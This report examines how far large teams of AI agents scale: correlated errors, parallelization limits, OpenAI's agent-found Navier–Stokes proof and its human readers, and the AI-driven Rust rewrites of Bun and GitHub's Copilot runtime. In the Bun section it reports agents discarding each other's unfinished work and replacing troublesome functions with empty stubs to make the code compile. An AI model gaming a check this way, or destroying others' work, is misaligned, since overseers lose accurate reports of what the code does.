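One study tested up to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 debating copies produced only as much variety as 1.8 independent agents. When copies reread only their own answers, 30 of them produced as much variety as about six independent agents. In a curve fitted to the copies that reread only their own answers, the correlation between copies falls slowly as the team grows. If the curve held for larger teams, a tenfold increase to 300 copies would only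 double the effective number of agents, to about 12.

Debate also did little for accuracy beyond making the copies reconsider their answers. Copies that simply reread their own answers improved by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after debate was within 3 points of accuracy after rereading. On the arithmetic problems, even copies that read answers to unrelated questions improved about as much as those that reread their own.

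Low variety is not always bad, since 30 copies that all give the right answer also count as one copy. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether copies were right and wrong on the same questions, and found a similar limit. Among the arrangements they tried, only teams that mixed three families of models avoided this limit. They mainly tested small open models, with a check on one commercial model.

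Mixing models can also make a team perform worse, because some members are weaker than others. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a central agent did an average of 12.6 percentage points worse than teams that used only the strong model. Mixed debating teams did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger members.

Correlated errors matter less when agents work on different parts of a task than when they choose an approach or check the result. Thirty copies of a model with identical habits can still write 30 different modules. But if each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw, three reviewers with independent blind spots all miss it 0.1% of the time, while three with identical blind spots all miss it 10% of the time. Mathematicians who use Lean partly avoid this problem because Lean checks proofs without relying on an AI model's reasoning.

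This cost is probably smaller for human experts, because they have learned from different teachers and made different mistakes. Phil Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The size of the human advantage is unknown, because the experiments did not test teams of human experts on the same questions. Trammell expects this advantage to shrink, since developers could deliberately train copies to differ more than people do.

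### Parallelization technology

Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, asks how much a huge number of AI researchers would speed up research. Unlike a factory, which can double its workers and machines to make twice as much of the same product, a laboratory gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice. More researchers therefore help only if somebody can give them different useful tasks to do at the same time and then combine the results.

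He calls whatever makes this possible parallelization technology. It includes software that coordinates agents, but also tools such as an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can use)

If a laboratory has 1,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 300, adding another 1,000 does not increase its effective research. If it could coordinate 600 of the researchers it already has, its effective research would double.

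Part of the limit would remain even if agents communicated perfectly, because some work has to be done in sequence. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and some of the calculations in a training run must follow others. Trammell points out that there are far too many possible experiments to avoid the wait by running them all at once. Just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

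The model matters most if AI systems come to do all AI research themselves. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- It improves at least as fast as research inputs. All the new researchers are useful, and the standard forecast of an explosion in technology is unaffected.
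- It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Suppose that over some period research becomes twice as hard while the number of AI researchers grows eightfold. If they can all usefully work together, progress becomes four times as fast. If the number who can usefully work together grows only fourfold, progress becomes twice as fast. If that number only doubles, the pace stays the same, even if the chips could run more copies.

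### The usual penalty for parallel research

Most forecasts instead assume a constant penalty, so that each doubling of parallel researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, raise total research input to the power 0.6 to allow for duplicated work. They also assume that researchers' labor accounts for half of progress and the computing used in experiments for the other half. The pace of progress therefore grows as the number of AI researchers raised to the power 0.3. They say they know of no good evidence for the value of 0.6.

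The table compares this assumption with a version that has the same penalty but also an invented limit on how many researchers a laboratory can coordinate, set at 100 times its original number.

| Growth in AI researchers | Pace with a constant penalty | Pace with a limit at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | 4 times |
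| 1,000,000 times | 63 times | 4 times |

The two assumptions give identical results up to the limit, so evidence from before a laboratory reaches it cannot distinguish them. This is a problem for the common method of inferring returns from past growth rates, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, there is little historical evidence about the limit. The difference could become important quickly, because even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand a fully automated research workforce 100-fold, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

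A third option is a penalty that gets worse with size. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses an exponent of roughly 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. At those values, the fivefold increase multiplies progress by 3.1 and the fiftyfold increase by only 3.2. These exponents are also assumptions, and the essay assumes that AI researchers have overcome their lack of diversity. Still, a worsening penalty fits the channel model and most of the evidence from human teams better than a constant one does.

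### How copies compare with experts

The experiments contradict the strong claim that copies avoid coordination costs. Agents in teams used several times as many turns, failed to share information and did not check the program as a whole. But these problems came from particular arrangements, and developers can rearrange agents much faster than they could reorganize people. Srinivasan and colleagues specify each agent's role, tools and contacts in a single file. To try a different structure, they edit the file and run the project again.

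Researchers ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times. Cummings, by contrast, found no published randomized trial of team size in science, where a single project takes years. Methods for running agents in parallel may therefore improve faster than the management of human teams ever has, at least on tasks that researchers can score.

Trammell expects a large one-time gain from replacing human researchers with AI, because new copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. After that, further growth would again depend on better coordination. Coordination takes up experts' working hours, whereas for copies it mainly takes computing and waiting time, which a developer may accept if computing is cheap.

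Coordination costs on both sides determine how many experts it takes to keep up. Suppose that the output of copies grows as their number to the power θ_C, and the understanding of experts grows as their number to the power θ_E. If the number of copies grows *g*-fold and people need to understand all the output, the number of experts must grow by a factor of

*g*^(θ_C/θ_E)

If both exponents are 0.8, a hundred times as many copies produce about 40 times as much, and understanding it takes a hundred times as many experts. If θ_C is only 0.3 and the experts' exponent is still 0.8, the same increase in copies produces about four times as much, and 5.6 times as many experts can understand it. Diminishing returns among agents can therefore help human experts considerably, but only if the agents' returns diminish faster than the experts' do.

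Nobody has reliably measured θ_C for large teams of current agents. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size added agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

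## The Navier–Stokes proof: 10,000 agents and its human readers

In September 2026 a team of about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, which specialists then had to learn to explain. OpenAI published figures on how the agents worked, and mathematicians have since published papers that show how much of the proof they understand.

### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. In suitable units they are

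∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f and ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is an outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid. The term (u·∇)u accounts for the fluid carrying its own motion along, and Δu for viscosity, which evens out differences in speed. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The agents proved that it can. Their fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force produces a vortex that spirals inward as it shrinks and stretches. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) compares the vortex to spaghetti. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, but its total energy stays finite.

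The official problem allows an outside force, which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls a controversial loophole. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force. Its computer-checked version has about 600,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

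### How OpenAI organized the run

OpenAI started on September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It first assigned its agents to all the open problems and a few other questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and each agent could message only others in its group.

For Navier–Stokes, some groups received the versions of the problem that require proving that flows stay smooth, and others received the versions that require proving that flows can break down. This takes more computing than working on only one side, but nobody has to agree on the answer before the work starts.

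A separate group of nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The group proved that these equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. During the run, it also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training.

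OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

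Codex did the job of the link persons in the simple model of coordination. OpenAI's staff decided when to use it this way and where to send more agents, so the agents did not coordinate the whole effort themselves. Most of the possible channels were between the 10,000 agents in the successful group, and OpenAI has not described how those agents divided their work.

### Three messages an hour

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 270 each if there were 10,000 of them. Over 88 hours, that is about three messages an hour per agent. A group of 10,000 has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, communication channels. Even if each message had gone to only one recipient and each had been between a different pair of agents, they would have used only about 5% of the channels.

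If every message had gone to the whole group, each agent would have received more than 30,000 an hour. Agents therefore probably wrote to a few others at a time or read only a small part of what the group posted.

The agents also produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 for each message. If we assume for illustration that the average message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of the output. But reading a message uses input tokens, which OpenAI did not report, and one message can have many readers. The figures suggest that agents worked alone most of the time, but they don't show how much computing went into coordination.

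These averages are rough because the number of agents changed during the run and the message count may include groups that did not find the proof.

Nothing shows how a smaller team would have done on the same problem. The run took at most 880,000 agent-hours (10,000 agents for 88 hours), compared with about 5,000 for the Euler proof. The two efforts can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent, because the problems differ and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler proof to build on. To estimate one, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, preferably several times each. Such a test would be expensive at full size. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes alone cost $6 million to $10 million.

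### Correct, but hard to learn from

OpenAI released a 166-page paper, drafted by AI, with the Lean proof. Two weeks later, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans". It did not explain which parts were important, which were routine or how one idea led to another. He expected the paper to help the field after serious rewriting. Schneider (2026) wrote in *Headlines and inside stories* on September 24 that mathematicians were still working on the proof.

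The Lean version was little help to these readers. It has about 230,000 lines, more than 50 times as many as the hardest proof in the Equational Theories Project, and it does not follow the paper exactly. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean version often makes stronger assumptions. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order, and the corresponding Lean estimate requires one more derivative of the input for the same bound. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but a mathematician who gets stuck on a step in the paper may not find the same step in Lean.

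People who directed an AI system themselves had similar trouble. On August 15, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Lean confirmed the proof, but the AI models' English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The two worked through the steps one at a time and rewrote them. Buckmaster was still unhappy with the text when events pushed them to publish more than three weeks later.

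A conversation worked better. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas of the Euler proof over the phone, which he called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication". Buckmaster could select what another expert needed to hear because he had already worked out which steps mattered.

### Using the theorem before understanding the proof

Usable understanding includes being able to check, apply and explain a result, and these abilities developed at different times. Lean had checked the proof before OpenAI announced it. Mathematicians began to apply the theorem within weeks, while many still found the proof unreadable.

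*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) relies on the statement of the theorem but on almost nothing from the agents' proof. It starts from any smooth flow, makes the fluid stand still in a small region and places a copy of OpenAI's vortex there. A small change to the outside force makes up for the errors at the edges.

In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) noticed that the force in OpenAI's construction is smooth but not analytic. An analytic function equals a power series near every point, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. They collected the relevant properties of the vortex from the manuscript and proved that a class of similar flows cannot break down if the force is analytic in space. By the end of September, specialists had therefore found a limit on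 what the method can do, although they had not yet published a full explanation of it.

### Two readers and two halves

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the fullest explanation, dividing the proof into two parts. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), first posted in September, constructs the collapsing vortex. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) followed on November 4, 57 days after OpenAI's announcement. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics. Their two parts run to about 280 pages, compared with 166 in the paper they explain.

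The vortex in Part I does not solve the equations by itself. In a ring-shaped region around its axis, the flow lacks some of the momentum the equations require, and the shortfall becomes infinite as the vortex collapses. An outside force could supply the missing momentum, but it would also become infinite, and the problem requires a smooth force.

In Part II, rapidly oscillating currents called pulses supply the missing momentum instead. A pulse can transport momentum even though its velocity averages to zero, just as a cosine averages to zero while its square averages to one half. A pulse *a* times as strong transports *a*² times as much momentum. Since *a*² is never negative, a pulse can transport momentum in its own direction but not in the opposite one.

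Suppose there are two kinds of pulse, which transport momentum in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the amount each transports is the square of its strength. If the missing amount is (5, 3), it equals 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), so pulses of strength 2 and 1 supply it. If the missing amount is (1, 3), it equals 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1), and pulses can't supply it because no real number has a square of −1. The missing amount must therefore lie between the two directions everywhere in the ring. Lei and Ren call this the cone condition, and much of Part I consists of shaping the vortex to satisfy it.

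The main pulses leave smaller errors, which can point in any direction. By then, however, a small adjustment to a strength can either raise or lower its square. Raising a strength from 2 to 2.1 raises its square from 4 to 4.41, and lowering it to 1.9 lowers the square to 3.61. Repeated corrections reduce the errors until what is left is smooth and can serve as the outside force. The corrections stay inside the ring and don't change the flow outside it. The speed of that outer flow grows at least as fast as a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2) near the moment of collapse, t = 1. Because δ is a positive number below 1/200, this minimum speed grows slightly more than tenfold whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100.

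The work is modular in that Part II lists six properties the vortex must have, and a reader who accepts them can start there without reading Part I. But Part I also requires the cone condition, and the reason for it is what the pulses in Part II can do. Somebody who learned only Part I could check that the vortex satisfies the condition without knowing why it has to. As with the faulty simulation at ATLAS, a few people need to understand both parts of the work.

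Lei and Ren signed both parts, so it is unclear whether they also divided the reading. Either way, two people have only one line of communication between them. They also had a head start, since Lei had published on flows with this kind of symmetry since at least 2011, and the 57 days do not include the years it takes to train such a reader.

Lei and Ren's work also corrected the early impression, reported by Scientific American on the day of the announcement, that OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. As they describe it, the flow in the earlier constructions amplifies finer and finer layers of oscillation, each built on the previous ones, while in OpenAI's the vortex collapses as a whole and the pulses supply the momentum it lacks.

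### From explaining the proof to changing it

On November 27, 80 days after the announcement, Lei and Ren (2026) published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, a self-contained version of about 120 pages. It keeps two of OpenAI's ideas. The first confines changes in the vortex to a limited region by keeping five integrals of the flow and the pressure on the axis at their required values. The second uses two families of pulses under the cone condition.

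Much of the rest turned out to be replaceable. The original construction needed three stages, called main pulse, steepening and waiting, to bring the outer part of the vortex into balance. Lei and Ren instead make the speed along the axis, *U*ᶻ, a fixed multiple of the speed around it, *U*ᶿ:

*U*ᶻ = √((1 + ε²)/2) · *U*ᶿ

The difference that has to be controlled is then

(*U*ᶻ)² − (*U*ᶿ)²/2 = ε²(*U*ᶿ)²/2

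and they can set it by choosing the single number ε, which makes all three stages unnecessary. They also build the vortex in a finite number of steps, where the earlier version added up an infinite series of corrections.

Removing a stage from the proof is much better evidence of understanding than a correct summary would be, because it requires knowing what the stage was for and finding another way to do it. The simplified version also addresses Gómez-Serrano's complaint, since it separates the ideas that matter from steps that other methods can replace.

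It is harder to judge how much of this understanding is Lei and Ren's own. They acknowledge using AI tools to "help prepare and polish" Part II, which could mean anything from correcting the English to working out arguments. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which raises a concern about Lemma 8.6, also used a ChatGPT model to compare the paper with the Lean code, and the model's output agreed with that concern. Nobody has compared readers with and without such tools, so it is unknown how much time the tools saved.

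### How many people read it

Nobody has counted the proof's readers, but Lei, Ren, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol published detailed work that drew on the manuscript, and others have used the theorem or commented on parts of the paper. Lei and Ren took 57 days to complete their two-part account, about 15.5 times the length of the run.

These readers published in small, separate groups, and some of them did the same work. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the core of the vortex in OpenAI's notation, with a quantity *q* that measures its size and a small exponent *h*. Lei and Ren use λ and δ instead, so a mathematician who reads both has to work out that *q* = λ² and *h* = δ/2. Constantin and colleagues extracted their own list of the vortex's properties. Some of this repetition is useful, because separate readers can catch each other's mistakes, but a shared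 guide in the first week could have spared each group part of the work.

The main delay seems to have come from poor exposition rather than from coordination among the readers. OpenAI's paper left out the explanations that a human author would normally give, and Lei and Ren had to reconstruct them. Later readers could start from their version and skip most of that work, so a reader added in December should need less time than one added in September.

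### Why a few readers could be enough

Very few people were needed to understand what 10,000 agents had found, because the agents had already discarded nearly everything they tried. If each page contains about 1,000 tokens, the paper has about 166,000 tokens, or roughly one for every 780,000 the agents produced. The number of agents is therefore a poor predictor of how many readers a result requires, since a proof of the same length found by 100 agents could have been just as hard to read.

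Suppose OpenAI released a proof as difficult as this one every 88 hours, and each took two specialists 57 days to explain. About 16 proofs would be under study at any time, which would require 32 specialists. If the proofs were unrelated, the pairs would not need to talk to one another, so the number of specialists would grow in proportion to the number of proofs, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 1.

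But each pair would need the right background, and most proofs will attract less interest. Specialists had good reasons to put other work aside for this one, because it settled a question that had been open for about 90 years and its origin made headlines.

OpenAI's next release, in October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days problems found by authors or readers had led to three withdrawals, all for a sign error, and fourteen revisions. If every family needed two specialists for eight weeks, mathematicians would have to find 744 people with suitable training. Many of the results are probably easier to understand than the Navier–Stokes proof, and some may not be worth explaining at all, but specialists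 also have to decide which ones are.

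## A few engineers supervising AI-written software

Programmers can skip reading much of the code an AI agent writes, because they can run the program and see whether it works. In 2026 Anthropic and GitHub each used agents to rewrite a large program, with one engineer doing most of the supervision. Both companies sell coding agents, so they had reasons to present the results favorably.

### Two programs rewritten in Rust

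Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier.

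Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

Within minutes, agents sharing a copy of the code were running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work, until Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. He stopped this by telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The compiler's list of about 16,000 errors, grouped by module, helped divide the work by giving every agent something to fix.

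GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. Stephen Toub, who led the project, writes in GitHub's account of it, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents. GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates reviewed the work and connected the new code to other software. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub kept releasing new versions while it gradually replaced the old code through 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main code.

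| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size in Rust | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| How the new code replaced the old | all at once | in 128 pull requests |
| Makers' estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for a year or two |

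The estimates in the last row come from Sumner and from a passage by Toub quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026). No team rewrote either program without AI for comparison.

### What people read and what they left to tests

Sumner's change to Bun's main code added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night. He read the translation guide, watched the agents' output for problems and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences from the original. He also compared much of the new code with the old, side by side.

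For the rest he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. On Linux there were more than 60,000, containing almost 1.4 million checks. Because they were in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, and he confirmed that they were running. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. He adopted the new code once every test had passed.

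GitHub also combined automated tests with human review, and Jovanović writes that no human read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines each. If a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, reading the whole program once would take about 2,700 hours, or nearly five people working full time for the length of the project.

Bun's tests and reviewers missed at least 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust removes this kind of check from finished programs, which also removed the step that added the file. Part of Bun's development server then failed for users, although it still worked in the version that programmers use for debugging. A person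 comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference, and so could two AI reviewers that were copies of the agent that wrote the Rust version.

In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code, its coding tool, about five weeks after Sumner adopted it, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with 100 billion generated inputs. That testing led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. The code doesn't yet get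 the full benefit of Rust, because about 13,000 sections are marked "unsafe", which means the compiler can't fully check how they use memory.

Sumner also argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the agents translated it so literally. This is plausible, though nobody has tested the team on it. Bun is also an unusually easy case, because the engineers already knew the program's design and could refer to the old version to see what the new one should do. If agents wrote 780,000 lines of a new program, no one would start with that knowledge.

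### Whether reviewing has become the bottleneck

If agents write code faster than people can review it, either finished changes should pile up or people should approve them with less scrutiny. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests that Copilot had written, all with public records of its work. No person intervened in 58% of them, and the typical exchange in the rest had only two rounds. After a person first intervened, Copilot took about 21 fewer steps and eight fewer minutes than it had for its initial work, and many requests were for small changes. But some developers had to repeat themselves or start again with a new pull request.

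Nadi's figures show that people often say little to the agent, but not how much of its code they read. If nobody intervened in a pull request, somebody may have read it closely and approved it, approved it without reading it, rejected it or forgotten it.

Most of the other measurements describe older tools. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's 2026 follow-up was unreliable because so many developers refused to work without AI. The 2025 result is good evidence that developers misjudged how those tools affected their speed, but we can't infer much from it about current agents.

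Liang also cites two larger sources. In a 2024 survey of about 39,000 professionals by DORA, a Google research program, 75% felt more productive with AI. Yet each 25% increase in AI use was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and a 7.2% drop in stability. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, examined data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. The developers wrote more code with AI, but their companies did not deliver software any faster.

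A shortage of reviewing time would explain both results, but so would slow testing, unclear requirements or a habit of attempting larger changes. The evidence suggests that something other than writing code now limits many teams, but it doesn't establish that reviewing is the limit.

Teams can respond to a shortage of reviewers by adding people, using AI reviewers or reading less. Sumner relied on AI reviewers and selective reading, while GitHub relied on colleagues who did not read everything. AI review seems widespread. GitHub's promotional post *Copilot* reports a monthly total of 1.2 million pull requests and "millions" of code reviews for the agent. None of these sources shows whether companies are also adding people, because none counts human reviewers before and after a team adopts agents.

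### The novelty bottleneck

Liang offers a theoretical reason to expect that people will remain the limit even as agents improve. The model treats a task as *E* small decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are new, meaning that the agent can't work out what the person wants from what it already knows. The human effort is the sum of specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the work into pieces:

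human effort = (ν + *c*_v + *c*_c + *c*_d) · *E*

The three *c* terms are the average effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are new. Specifying a decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting an error takes two. The weaker agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of new ones right. The better agent gets 99% and 70% right, and catches 80% of its own errors. The simulation leaves out the effort of dividing the work.

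| Human effort per 100 decisions | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 30 | 30 |
| Checking | 5 | 2 |
| Correcting | 49 | 4 |
| Total | 84 | 36 |

With the better agent, people do less than half as much work, and most of that work is specifying the task. But with either agent, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing. If a tenth of a calculation must run in sequence, adding processors can't make the whole calculation more than ten times faster.

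Liang concludes that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four terms vanish, in which case it doesn't depend on size at all. Liang concedes that this follows almost directly from the assumption that each kind of effort takes a fixed amount per decision. The simulations only work out the consequences of that assumption, so the conclusion is only as well supported as the five assumptions behind it.

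| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent. | One general instruction can settle many decisions, so specifying may grow more slowly than the task. |
| A decision is either new or routine. | An agent may guess right 70% of the time. People do less per decision, but their effort stays proportional. |
| People must inspect the output. | Tests or proof checkers can do the checking, so that it takes people the same effort at any size. |
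| People know what they want at the start. | If they find out along the way, they must be more involved. If agents pursue goals of their own, the model doesn't apply. |
| Agents don't learn during a task. | New decisions become rarer as the work goes on, so specifying may grow very slowly. |

Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of learning during a task. Suppose the chance that a decision is new falls as 1/*t*, where *t* counts the decisions so far. A task of 1,000 decisions then contains about 7.5 new ones, and a task of 10,000 contains only 9.8. But total human effort would still grow in proportion to the task if people had to check a fixed share of the output. Automatic checking could reduce that work, but it wouldn't settle the new decisions, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted.

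The result therefore fails only if at least two assumptions fail, so that specifying and checking both grow more slowly. Correcting and dividing must also stop growing as fast as the task. The Bun rewrite came close to meeting all these conditions. One guide covered 1,448 files, the compiler and the tests did most of the checking, and Sumner corrected errors by changing the agents' instructions instead of the code. If Bun had been twice as large, the guide might have taken little longer to write. But he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents, and a larger program could have kept him watching for longer.

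The number of changes people inspect doesn't have to grow with the output either. A reviewer who examines 299 randomly chosen changes and finds no faults can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty, whether there are 10,000 changes or a million. With a million changes, though, that could still leave nearly 10,000 faulty ones. Sampling works when people can tolerate some errors, but it can't rule out a single disastrous one.

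Liang also understates how much better agents can help. An agent that gets 90% of steps right can take only two steps between checks if it is to have an 80% chance of making no errors in them. At 99% it can take 22 steps, and at 99.9%, 223. Liang says that checks become less frequent "only logarithmically" as agents improve, but each tenfold reduction in errors makes checks about ten times less frequent. The effort of checking can stay proportional to the size of the task and still become small enough for a few people to manage.

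The model is hard to test because nobody has an independent way to measure ν. Liang explains the METR result by saying that the developers' tasks must have had many new decisions. If AI had made the developers faster, Liang could have used the same model to explain that by saying the tasks had fewer new decisions.

### Whether better agents call for smaller teams

Liang extends the model to *n* engineers who each use agents and share one job. With the costs in the paper's fourth section, the time to finish is

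time = *E*/(*n*τ) + (β + γτ)·*n*

Here τ (tau) is an engineer's output with agents divided by their output without them. β is the time spent keeping people's plans consistent, and γτ is the time spent integrating their output, which rises as the agents produce more. The fastest team has √(*E*/(τ(β + γτ))) members. This team size shrinks as τ rises, which Liang calls an "AI-era Brooks's Law".

For a job of 5,000 units, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, Liang calculates that the best team shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that multiply output by ten (τ = 10). The time falls from 100 to about 55. The arithmetic is correct, but the 100-person figure is for γ at zero, and with γ at 0.1 it would be 91. The best team size also falls faster than 1/√τ, the rate Liang states, because in the paper's table the amount of work shrinks as τ rises.

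Most of the drop would happen even if integration didn't become harder. If γ were zero throughout, the best team size would still fall from 100 to 32. When each engineer produces ten times as much, there is less work to share, so a large team saves less time by dividing it but has just as much coordination to do.

A company with an endless list of useful work may want the most output instead of the earliest finish, a case that Liang doesn't consider. In the simple channel model, if each engineer produces τ and each channel costs β + γτ, then

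output = τ*n* − (β + γτ)·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

The best size is now about τ/(β + γτ) + 1/2, which rises with τ.

| Output per engineer with agents | Best team for finishing 5,000 units soonest | Best team for most output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times (no gain) | 91 | 2 |
| 2 times | 60 | 3 |
| 5 times | 32 | 5 or 6 |
| 10 times | 18 | 7 |

Both columns use the same β and γ. As agents improve further, the number in the last column approaches 1/γ, which is ten, because integration eventually takes up everything an eleventh engineer would add.

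This second result also assumes that the agents keep working while their engineers talk, because the formula values planning time at what an engineer would produce without AI. If the agents stop and wait, each hour of talk loses τ times as much output, and the best team shrinks from two people to one. Whether better agents call for smaller teams depends on what the team is trying to do and on how long its agents can work unattended.

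Liang also states that five engineers with the best agents can match 50 without any. In the model, the five finish slightly sooner, in 107.5 units of time compared with 125, but only because Liang assumes that agents multiply each engineer's output by ten. No one measured such teams. Liang's practical advice, that three to five people with the best agents outperform 20 with weaker tools, doesn't always hold even in the model, where 20 people whose agents multiply output by five would finish in 70 units.

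The formulas also leave out the effort of learning how the finished program works. When 18 people do a job that once took 100, each is responsible for more than five times as much of the program. They may deliver it sooner but be unable to explain their parts to whoever maintains it next.
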